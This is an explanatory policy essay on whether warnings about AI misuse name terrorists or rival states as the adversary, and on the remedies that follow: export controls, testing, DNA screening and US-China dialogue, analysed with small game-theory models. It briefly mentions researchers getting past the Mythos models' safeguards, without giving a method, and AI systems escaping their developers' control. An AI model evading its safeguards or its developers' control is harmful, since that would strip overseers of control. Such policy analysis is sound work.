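# Terrorists or rival states: who the adversary is in warnings about AI misuse

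## Why it matters who a misuse warning names

A misuse warning is a public claim that someone will deliberately use artificial intelligence (AI) to cause serious harm. Scientists, AI companies, intelligence agencies and politicians all issue such warnings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse warnings concern only malicious use. They don't cover unintended harm, however serious, such as harm from an AI system that gives bad medical advice or escapes its developers' control.

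Every misuse warning therefore needs a named adversary, the actor whom the speaker presents as the one who will do the harm. In debates about AI, this is usually a non-state actor or a rival state. A non-state actor is a terrorist group, a criminal gang or an individual not acting for a government. The UN Security Council used a similar definition in 2004, when it required all countries to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* gives that definition as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A rival state is a government that the speaker treats as a hostile competitor, usually China but sometimes Russia, Iran or North Korea.

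### One capability, two adversaries

One example is the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Attackers most prize "zero-days", flaws that have no fix yet. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through a programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026).

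If the adversary is a ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, the danger is that AI gives it the skill to do harm it already intends. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in January 2024, in *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, that AI lowers the barrier for novice criminals, hackers for hire and politically motivated hackers. The gang will not train its own model. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC expected most groups to use or adapt models that others had released. The natural remedy is therefore to keep the tool away from the gang by screening customers, building in safeguards and thinking carefully before releasing a model for anyone to download. Other governments look like possible partners, since a gang can attack a hospital in Shanghai as easily as one in London.

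If the adversary is a rival state's intelligence service, screening customers will slow it down only a little, because it already employs skilled hackers and may have the money and data to build its own models. The NCSC thought that in the near term only highly capable states could get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. The obvious remedies are to deny the rival the means of building models, to stay ahead of it, and to keep foreigners away from the best domestic systems.

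The US Commerce Department took this last course on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. One of the two legal grounds was an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries including China and Russia, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Press reports, however, traced the order to researchers' discovery of a way past the models' safeguards to their full hacking abilities, which a ransomware gang could also have used. If Commerce had been thinking of such a gang, the obvious response would have been to have the safeguard fixed. Instead it restricted access by nationality, and Anthropic, which could not sort its users that way at short notice, switched the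 models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, according to Cyber Security News in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Warnings about either adversary have some basis. Google's analysts see both state-linked groups and criminals taking up AI, as Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*. Some remedies work whichever adversary a warning names. Fixing a software flaw, for example, protects against both criminals and spies, and about 50 organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The choice of adversary matters most for remedies that depend on other governments, because it determines whether a rival state is treated as a partner or a target.

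### The vocabulary of remedies

Nonproliferation is policy meant to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. Racing means speeding up one's own AI development mainly to stay ahead of a rival or catch up with it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the common term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole. Unlike a weapon, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy.

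Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In AI they apply chiefly to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent companies letters requiring licences to sell such goods to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. But Resolution 1540 requires export controls in order to keep weapons materials from non-state actors, so an export control does not always mean that the adversary is a rival state. The term "nonproliferation" is just as ambiguous. Hatz describes proposals that treat chips the way nuclear treaties treat fissile material, and some of them would withhold chips from whole countries that decline to join.

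Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than with the means it already had, so it can't be measured without specifying the actor. A model that turns a novice into a competent hacker may add little to a team of professionals, and one that helps professionals find new zero-days may be too hard for a novice to use. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises AI developers for routinely leaving their assumptions about the attacker unstated or inconsistent. Zhang proposes that before testing a model, they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

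Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. Zhang cites an estimate that such models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. A government that wants to keep a capability from terrorists therefore has to worry about what companies in other countries publish.

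### Adversaries who fit neither category

A proxy is a non-state group that acts for a state or under its protection. Under a literal reading of the UN definition, a hacking crew counts as a non-state actor even if a spy agency secretly pays it and gives it orders. Other gangs work for their own profit in countries whose police leave them alone. In that case the adversary is a criminal gang, but a government that wants to stop the attacks can't have its members arrested and has to put pressure on the state that shelters them.

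North Korea's government steals partly for money. The NCSC, in *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, describes its hackers as raising revenue to get round sanctions while also collecting intelligence. Small "rogue" states don't fit neatly into the category of either terrorist or rival state. They are hostile governments, but they are too poor to compete at the frontier of AI, and people propose nonproliferation as the remedy for them, as they do for terrorists. These states matter in practice because, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" towards weapons of mass destruction.

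Gangs and governments also share suppliers. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, from January 2024, the NCSC expected criminal and commercial markets to sell better AI tools to both. Victims may also not know who attacked them. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Chan warns that a non-state group could disguise an attack as another country's. Qi Haotian, in the same collection, doubts that a simple distinction between state and non-state can guide policy, because models, talent and cloud services constantly move between the two. The distinction is still useful for reading warnings, because the warnings rely on it.

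### How to read a warning

Readers can classify most documents by asking whom the author names first, what harm the author attributes to them, and which remedy follows. It also helps to ask whether that remedy would still make sense with a different adversary.

In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. The US National Security Agency published it as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The agencies wrote of "malicious actors" and "adversaries" and named no country or gang. They warned of faster and more complex attacks and recommended quicker patching, fewer outdated systems and rehearsed plans for a breach, all of which work against any attacker. In the press, however, Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months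 away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the advice to concerns that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would catch up with American AI. Anyone who read only the coverage would take the statement as a warning about rival states.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, named "state and non-state actors" together in its report on *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). The report's 16 policy options include better information-sharing, more testing and a trained workforce. None of them denies anything to a foreign country, so the order of the names doesn't matter in this report.

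In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency issued a joint advisory whose title accuses "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies" of distilling American models (NSA, 2026). Distilling means training one model on the outputs of another. Here the adversary is a set of firms in a rival state, and the harm in the title is copying, which reduces American companies' lead. The accusation becomes a misuse warning only if someone adds that the copies will be used in an attack.

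### The choice as a game between two states

Suppose two rival governments must each decide whether to restrict dangerous AI models. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the logic.

In the first case, terrorists are the danger. A state loses 2 by restricting its AI systems. Each state loses 10 if there is an attack, which has a probability of 0.1 if both states restrict and 0.5 otherwise. One lax state is enough to keep the probability at 0.5 because of what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users go to whichever country's systems are least restricted. If both states restrict, each expects to lose 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. If neither does, each expects to lose 0.5 × 10 = 5. If only one restricts, it expects to lose 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, while the lax state expects to lose 5. In the table, the first number in each cell is State A's payoff.

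| Terrorists as the danger | B restricts | B stays lax |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | −3, −3 | −7, −5 |
| A stays lax | −5, −7 | −5, −5 |

A does better to restrict if B restricts (−3 against −5) and to stay lax if B stays lax (−5 against −7). This is an assurance game, also called a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so. It has two stable outcomes, both restricting and neither restricting. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) distinguishes the stag hunt from harsher games by motive, since its players defect only out of fear that the other will.

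Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restricting. A should restrict if −3*p* − 7(1 − *p*) is at least −5, that is, if *p* is at least one half. Two governments can therefore reach the better outcome if each thinks the other is more likely than not to keep its word.

Now make the rival the danger, and let the choice be whether to race.

| The rival as the danger | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
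| A holds back | 0, 0 | −7, 3 |
| A races | 3, −7 | −4, −4 |

If B holds back, A gains by racing (3 against 0). If B races, A still does better by racing (−4 against −7), so A's beliefs about B no longer matter. Both race and end up at −4 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Capability races are conventionally treated as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These are the standard examples of the two games in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models.

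But states that fear terrorists are still rivals. If a state that stays lax while the other restricts also takes a strategic lead worth *g* from the other, its payoff in the first table becomes −5 + *g* and the restricting state's becomes −7 − *g*. Restricting is still the best reply to a state that restricts as long as *g* is below 2, because −3 is then greater than −5 + *g*. If *g* is above 2, staying lax is better whatever the other state does, and the terrorist case also becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

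Rivalry does damage well before that point. When the table includes *g*, the value of a lead, the trust each state needs rises to (2 + *g*)/4. A lead worth 1 raises it from one half to three quarters, and a lead worth 2 raises it to certainty.

The threshold is the harm from an attack, times the fall in the attack's probability when both states restrict, minus the burden of restricting: 10 × 0.4 − 2 = 2. If an attack did 100 in harm to each state, the threshold would be 38, and the two could be strong rivals and still cooperate. So the size of the harm in a warning about terrorists matters as much as the adversary it names. Oddly, good defences could remove the case for joint restriction, even between friendly states, if patching and preparation brought the harm from an attack below 5.

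Much of the disagreement about real policy can be described as a disagreement about *g*. Zheng Lefeng, in the same collection as Chan, argues that the aim is to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors without constraining either country's AI development. If that is feasible, *g* is small. Zhang gives a reason to doubt that it is feasible. The skills in biology, chemistry and coding that make a model commercially valuable seem to be the same ones that make it dangerous, so a country that holds back such a model gives up something its rival wants.

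Like the terrorist game, the racing game is not fixed. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, is an assurance game too. They reason that anyone who thinks such a system would give decisive military advantage must also expect a rival to consider attacking before it is finished, and must regard losing control of it as a mortal danger. The race could also wreck the winner's own democracy. In the second table, dangers like these are subtracted from the lone racer's payoff of 3. Once they exceed 3, holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back. Katzke and Futerman do not think this makes restraint easy. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China builds one if the United States does not. It rates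 the two results as equally disastrous, so it goes ahead.

It is also possible that neither side wants restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and only 1 each if both play safe, a situation game theorists call deadlock. It becomes a dilemma only because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, safe players can expect to earn 59, while unsafe players can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. The safe pair therefore does better once the risk of loss exceeds about 13%.

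### What the model leaves out

The argument depends most on the assumption that one lax state makes the other's restrictions useless. Suppose instead that one state's restrictions alone lower the probability of an attack to 0.2. The state that restricts then loses 4, while the lax one loses 2, which is less than the 3 it would lose by restricting too, so each would prefer that the other restrict. With these numbers, the states need to trust each other if the probability of an attack when only one restricts is above 0.3, and they bargain over which of them restricts if it is below. Open-weight models make the need for trust more likely in practice, because a model released in one country is available to everyone.

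The model also has only two players, both governments. In the simulations in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), races also broke out between companies, with or without states behind them. A government may sincerely want restrictions but be unable to enforce them on its own firms. Adding more countries makes the problem worse because each is another possible source of the lax AI model.

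Governments also face these choices year after year, and a state that cheats can expect the other to answer in kind. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives this as a reason why a repeated prisoner's dilemma may look more like a stag hunt. If each state in the racing game holds back until the other races, and then races for good, a state that cheats gains 3 once and loses 4 in every later round. Holding back is therefore better for any state that values each round at least 3/7 as much as the one before. This no longer holds if a single round can settle the contest forever, as the strongest advocates of racing believe.

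It also fails if no one can detect cheating. Drawing on the arms control literature, Katzke and Futerman say that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing other military secrets. They expect this to be manageable for a superintelligence project, which would stand out from ordinary work. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and states will rely on it for both.

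## The case for warning about terrorists and other non-state actors

People who warn about terrorists and other non-state actors are asking governments for something easier than arms control, which requires governments to limit what they build for themselves. Two rival states can keep developing AI for their armies and economies and still agree that a doomsday cult should get no help from it.

The threat of retaliation deters an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose. Governments usually meet both conditions. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian note in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) that even governments that sponsor terrorists tend to prefer limited, deniable operations, because they want to avoid a direct fight with a stronger enemy. A lone attacker may have no territory or economy to lose and may not plan to survive. AI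 also makes attackers harder to trace. Zheng Lefeng thinks this weakens the usual methods of counterterrorism, which rely on watching materials, money and chains of command.

Most terrorist groups want political results and have supporters whom a plague would also kill. Byman and Subrahmanian find that few groups have shown much interest in mass-casualty biological attacks, and they worry more about cults and the people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose.

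Lack of skill has held terrorists back. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had only limited success in weaponising chemical and biological agents, even though it had many scientists and engineers. The fear is that AI will supply the expertise that Aum had to recruit. Chan points out that access to models that reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad costs a few hundred dollars. Byman and Subrahmanian expect only a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and terrorists rarely abandon methods that work. Byman and Subrahmanian still want governments to test models for chemical and biological dangers, because even a small chance of a catastrophe justifies vigilance.

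Every government is a possible victim of non-state actors, so Qi Haotian can describe preventing AI misuse as shared security rather than a concession to a rival. American and Chinese laboratories make the vast majority of the top models, so an agreement between the two countries, enforced on a handful of companies, would do much to prevent misuse.

### An early version from a laboratory

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made much of this case to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help with the steps in making a biological weapon that require knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he said that models at the time could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from recent progress, he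 saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. He gave the senators only a coarse summary and offered private briefings to anyone who wanted more, so the public could not check the extrapolation.

Amodei's testimony never mentions terrorists or China. It refers to "bad actors" and, once, to "adversaries who do not share our values". But he warned that AI would "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc". Large states with their own weapons programmes can already do that, so the people added would be individuals, groups and perhaps small states. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified the same afternoon, mentioned terrorists explicitly. In the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he calls for regulators to recall any system that helps terrorists build biological weapons.

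Amodei's early warning was mainly about AI widening access to biological weapons, but his first recommendation fits rival states better than lone attackers. He wanted the United States to secure the whole supply chain, from chipmaking machines, which a lone attacker would not buy, to the finished models on companies' servers, so as to "maintain its lead while keeping these technologies out of the hands of bad actors". He argued that control of the supply chain would also give America "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead.

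### The Brookings-Tsinghua essays

The diplomatic programme for this position came from a private forum. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have brought American and Chinese experts together since October 2019. The forum had held 14 rounds of talks by the time CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). In February 2026, four participants published essays on non-state actors. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, wrote the first, and the others replied.

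Chan proposes that the two countries agree on common guidelines for deployed models, including limits on what the models will do in cyber, chemical and biological work, to prevent "safety arbitrage" between the two. They would also share information on people and groups that try to misuse models, including examples of their prompts, patterns of behaviour and apparent aims. They would open emergency channels so that each government can ask about a disguised attack before it retaliates.

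Sharing information looks the hardest of these. Chan concedes that past American and Chinese cooperation against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs was limited. He does not discuss the fact that a prompt that got past an American model's safeguards would also be useful to a Chinese intelligence officer, and that handing it over would reveal what American companies can see of their users. IAPS, a policy institute, proposes starting with something less sensitive in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Officials would first agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, then exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards.

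Michael O'Hanlon, a defence specialist at Brookings, likes Chan's ideas but doubts that anyone could verify compliance. Computers and biology laboratories are not as large or distinctive as nuclear facilities, and efforts to design a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention have failed so far. O'Hanlon sees some promise in screening people who want advanced DNA synthesis tools and in "societal verification" of what top scientists are doing, but he thinks such measures will probably work only if the major powers act with shared purpose. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence. He is asking for much more than Chan, who thinks rival powers can cooperate against terrorists while competing over almost everything else.

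Qi Haotian sets three conditions for cooperation. It should address specific problems, such as AI-enabled intrusions into hospitals or help with designing pathogens, and leave political values aside. It should proceed in small steps, such as parallel safety practices and limited technical exchanges, so that trust comes from practice. And it must not hold back development. Qi prefers stronger institutions and safeguards to broad limits on the spread of AI, which could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. This last condition seriously constrains nonproliferation, since Qi would accept limits only on clearly defined, high-risk uses.

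Zheng Lefeng asks how much of the nuclear system could work for AI. By Zheng's account, that system kept weapons from non-state actors in three ways: states strictly controlled materials and technology; they took on duties to police the institutions, companies and individuals within their borders; and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng thinks that controlling materials cannot do the same for AI, because models, computing power and data are already spread across the civilian economy. Zheng therefore relies on duties and norms, proposing that China and the United States agree on "red lines" for AI, take them to other countries, and work through the United Nations to clarify what each state must do to prevent misuse. Zheng cites as a precedent the two countries' 2024 agreement in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but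 admits that it was largely symbolic.

Zheng says that the two countries see the non-state threat in much the same way, but also that differing threat perceptions helped make their first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, fruitless. Both claims can be true if the countries disagreed in Geneva about something other than terrorists. That seems likely, since Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* describes the Geneva meeting as focused on military uses of AI.

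### What the two governments took up

Warnings about non-state actors let American and Chinese officials discuss misuse without accusing each other. A CISS commentary on the renewed official dialogue uses the three risk categories of the *International AI Safety Report* but narrows the first, malicious use, to "misuse by nonstate actors".

American officials have found the same language useful. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Semafor quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that talks with China would aim to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". In the same round of interviews, he called it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

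Chan's emergency channel has come closest to adoption. In September both governments agreed to set up a line for AI incidents, at a summit that otherwise produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. There has been less progress on common guidelines. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, but this would not commit either side to following them. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The wording quoted from both governments in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) covers views on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but does not mention sharing information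 on attackers.

The United States continued to treat China as an adversary despite the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen summit in November, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. After returning home, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

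### How the remedies would work

An attacker who wants an AI model's help can sign up as a customer, download an open-weight model, steal a closed one or build one from scratch. Amodei named the last three routes in 2023. Each remedy that supporters propose blocks one or two of these routes.

**Testing before release** shows a developer which models need restricting. Testers choose a type of attacker, such as a biology graduate with no experience of weapons, and measure how much more the model helps that person than books and search engines do. If it helps too much, the developer adds safeguards and tests again, or limits who gets the model. Amodei wanted models tested during training as well as before release. He wanted outside testers to be involved and national security dangers to take priority. He compared this to safety rules for cars and aeroplanes, but admitted that it is hard to discover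 everything a model can do without first releasing it widely, which is less of a problem for cars and aeroplanes. His third recommendation was therefore public money for research into measuring what models can do.

Governments and developers can also limit access to powerful AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, the AI pioneer who testified alongside Amodei and Russell, told the senators that governments should pay attention to who can use these systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he proposed licensing people and organisations and requiring them to evaluate and reduce potential harm. A developer can also release a model in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first. These limits don't help if someone steals the model, so Amodei asked for strict cyber security standards for companies that store models.

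Checks on customers resemble those at banks. A company confirms who the customer is, asks why they need a sensitive capability, watches for suspicious use and closes accounts. These checks work best against amateurs, who are also the people most likely to need the model. They work less well against organised criminals, and AI is making them harder to carry out. According to Byman and Subrahmanian, generative models can now produce convincing synthetic identities and forged documents. A banned user can also move to another company, which is the practical reason for Chan's exchange of information.

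**Screening of DNA orders** takes place outside the AI industry. Laboratories commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the buyer has a legitimate reason to want it. If the match is worrying, it refuses the order or asks questions. The great advantage of screening is that it applies no matter which AI model the attacker used, if any. But every supplier has to take part, or attackers will order from one that doesn't. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine can avoid the suppliers, which is why O'Hanlon would screen access to the machines. Biological design tools may also propose a sequence that works like a known toxin without closely resembling it, and Byman and Subrahmanian say that current protein models have few safeguards against such use.

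Open-weight models warrant caution because their release is irreversible. Bengio said in 2023 that training a large model cost around a hundred million dollars, but anyone could then adapt a published one to a new purpose very cheaply. As an immediate fix, he wanted governments to stop companies from releasing more of these large models, which seemed feasible because so few companies could train them. A milder option is to test an open-weight model as if its safeguards had already been removed, and publish it only if the result is tolerable.

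### Models spread more easily than uranium

Software is harder to control than fissile material. Uranium is scarce, and inspectors can discover a theft by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy a model without removing the original and then make more copies. Much of the spread of models is also legal. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generation models available for download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face on May 26, 2026. That figure includes many small models and variants, so it is a poor measure of danger, but it shows that Bengio's plan to restrain a few companies has become much harder to carry out.

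Supporters can reply that delay is valuable even if containment fails. Restricting closed models gives defenders roughly as much time as open-weight models take to catch up, perhaps six months to a year. This helps a lot in cyber security, because companies can fix flaws in the meantime. It helps less in biology, where vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare and the human immune system can't be fixed the way software can. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, would make using this time the main goal of policy, in place of nonproliferation.

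Supporters can also limit which uses they try to prevent. Zheng rejects comprehensive technology denial and wants to prevent only the most catastrophic uses. A biological weapon still requires materials, equipment and practical skill that a downloaded model doesn't provide, so governments can let the model spread and guard the later steps. Supporters don't have this option against cyberattacks, because the model's output may be all the attacker needs.

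Open-weight models also limit what a deal between the US and China can achieve. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and open-source policy. That may be the only kind of dialogue both governments will accept. But an attacker who can download a capable model doesn't need to look for the company with the weakest safeguards, so common guidelines that exclude open-weight models would leave much of Chan's safety arbitrage in place.

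### Who controls what the public can't have

Limits on access also give power to whoever sets them. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said the true nightmare was AI in the hands of one, two or three corporations and a few governments. He then asked Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, and Amodei agreed that reports of $300 million for a stake of at least 10% sounded broadly correct. Hawley had reason to be suspicious, because a company that asks for expensive safety rules may be sincere and still benefit when smaller competitors can't afford to follow them.

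Qi makes a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries, which could be shut out by rules that two rich powers wrote. Byman and Subrahmanian suggest that one of the greatest long-term dangers may be governments misusing AI at home in the name of counterterrorism, through surveillance that grows into political control.

Supporters have some good answers. The tests Amodei proposed would apply to Anthropic too, and he accepted that they might substantially slow the whole industry. Regulators can limit the rules to the most powerful models, which small companies don't train. Independent auditors can check the companies, and courts can oversee the surveillance. Bengio wanted research on defences against rogue AI done in several decentralised laboratories under multilateral oversight, partly to avoid an arms race.

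These answers work better for testing and DNA screening than for restrictions on open-weight models. Universities, small companies and poorer countries use downloadable models to get capable AI without a large company's permission. Restricting those models concentrates power even if the auditors are honest, so supporters need to show that a particular model is dangerous enough to justify restricting it.

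## The case for warning about rival states

Concentrated power also worries people who warn about rival states, but they most fear a foreign government's power. They generally accept that terrorists could use AI to kill many people. But a state has the money, staff and intent to use AI throughout its army, police and economy, and it might turn a lead of a few years into one that nobody can reverse. They regard a dictatorship gaining such a lead as the worst outcome.

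### What China would do with a lead

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave this view official backing in 2021. ASIS's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes its warning that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commission's reasoning was partly economic. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the commission's final report, says that the nation with the most resilient and productive economy will be best placed to lead the world. China could gain that position without attacking anyone, so this part of the argument is more a warning about American decline than about misuse.

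The commission wanted more federal money for research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking machines, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). It still thought America could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

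In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He expected the Communist Party to spread its AI wherever it supplies 5G networks, lends money for infrastructure or offers apps such as TikTok. He wanted companies, scientists and governments to pursue "absolute global dominance" for Western AI. He was less worried about cybercrime and other harmful acts. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) reported that he agreed AI would make them easier but thought defenders could use it too, for example to let people prove that they and their videos are real.

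Andreessen needs to explain why defensive AI is a good enough answer to criminals but not to China. His reason may be that a country that buys its networks and AI from China has already given the adversary access. That would be a good argument for offering such countries an alternative supplier, but a weaker one against safety rules at home, which Andreessen also opposed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most detailed account of the danger from rival states in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War as a model. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three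 years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner argues that a rival state with superintelligence could take away its enemies' means of retaliation, which people who worry more about terrorists count on to deter governments. Better sensors might find even the quietest nuclear submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage the missiles, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for any that were launched. Inside China, perfectly obedient robot police and near-perfect lie detection could make the Party's rule permanent, since its leader would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse an order.

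The Gulf War comparison is weakest here because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A government would have to be almost certain of destroying every missile before it dared to attack a nuclear power, and it couldn't rehearse the attack. Aschenbrenner admits many frictions could slow things down, but he thinks a decisive advantage requires no godlike inventions. He is describing a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a technological lead big enough for "complete world domination". In a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a researcher who studies Chinese technology explains how the idea shapes Silicon Valley's view of China, but is sceptical of it.

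Amodei did not mention China in his 2023 Senate testimony, but by October 2024 he was warning about autocracies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy, because it improves propaganda and surveillance, which are major tools of autocrats. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to avoid being overpowered and to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries. He doesn't think a tie would be safe. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argues that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Combined with its industrial base, that could give it a commanding lead in everything.

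### Winning first and negotiating later

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for an early safety treaty "fanciful". If a few months' lead could settle the contest, each side would be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other was cheating. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more.

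He wants the United States and its allies to get about two years ahead. A country with a two-month lead would have to race through the most dangerous stage of development without stopping to check that its systems were under control. With two years, it could give up six months of its lead for safety work. Once it was clear that America would win, America would offer China a deal. China would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation, and America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

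In his chapter, Aschenbrenner also warns that new biological weapons could become cheap enough for terrorists and that North Korea might steal a superintelligent model. But he thinks only American leadership can realistically produce a nonproliferation regime. Chan, by contrast, wants the two countries to cooperate against terrorists now, while they are still competing.

Amodei's plan, which he calls an "entente strategy", is similar. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better to accept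 the offer and stop competing.

Both plans require China not to attack as its position gets worse. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at the start, and he means the offer of a deal partly to head off a last-ditch attack. But the promise not to interfere would come from a country that had just gained the power to break it. China might reasonably want guarantees before then, but Aschenbrenner thinks no agreement would hold that early. Katzke and Futerman argue against racing partly because a rival might attack first.

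### How chip controls could buy time

Amodei makes the most careful case for export controls on chips. Models improve steadily as developers use more computing power to train them. Better methods also make training cheaper, and he guessed in early 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. Companies spend the savings on training better models, so they keep buying more chips even though each chip accomplishes more. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

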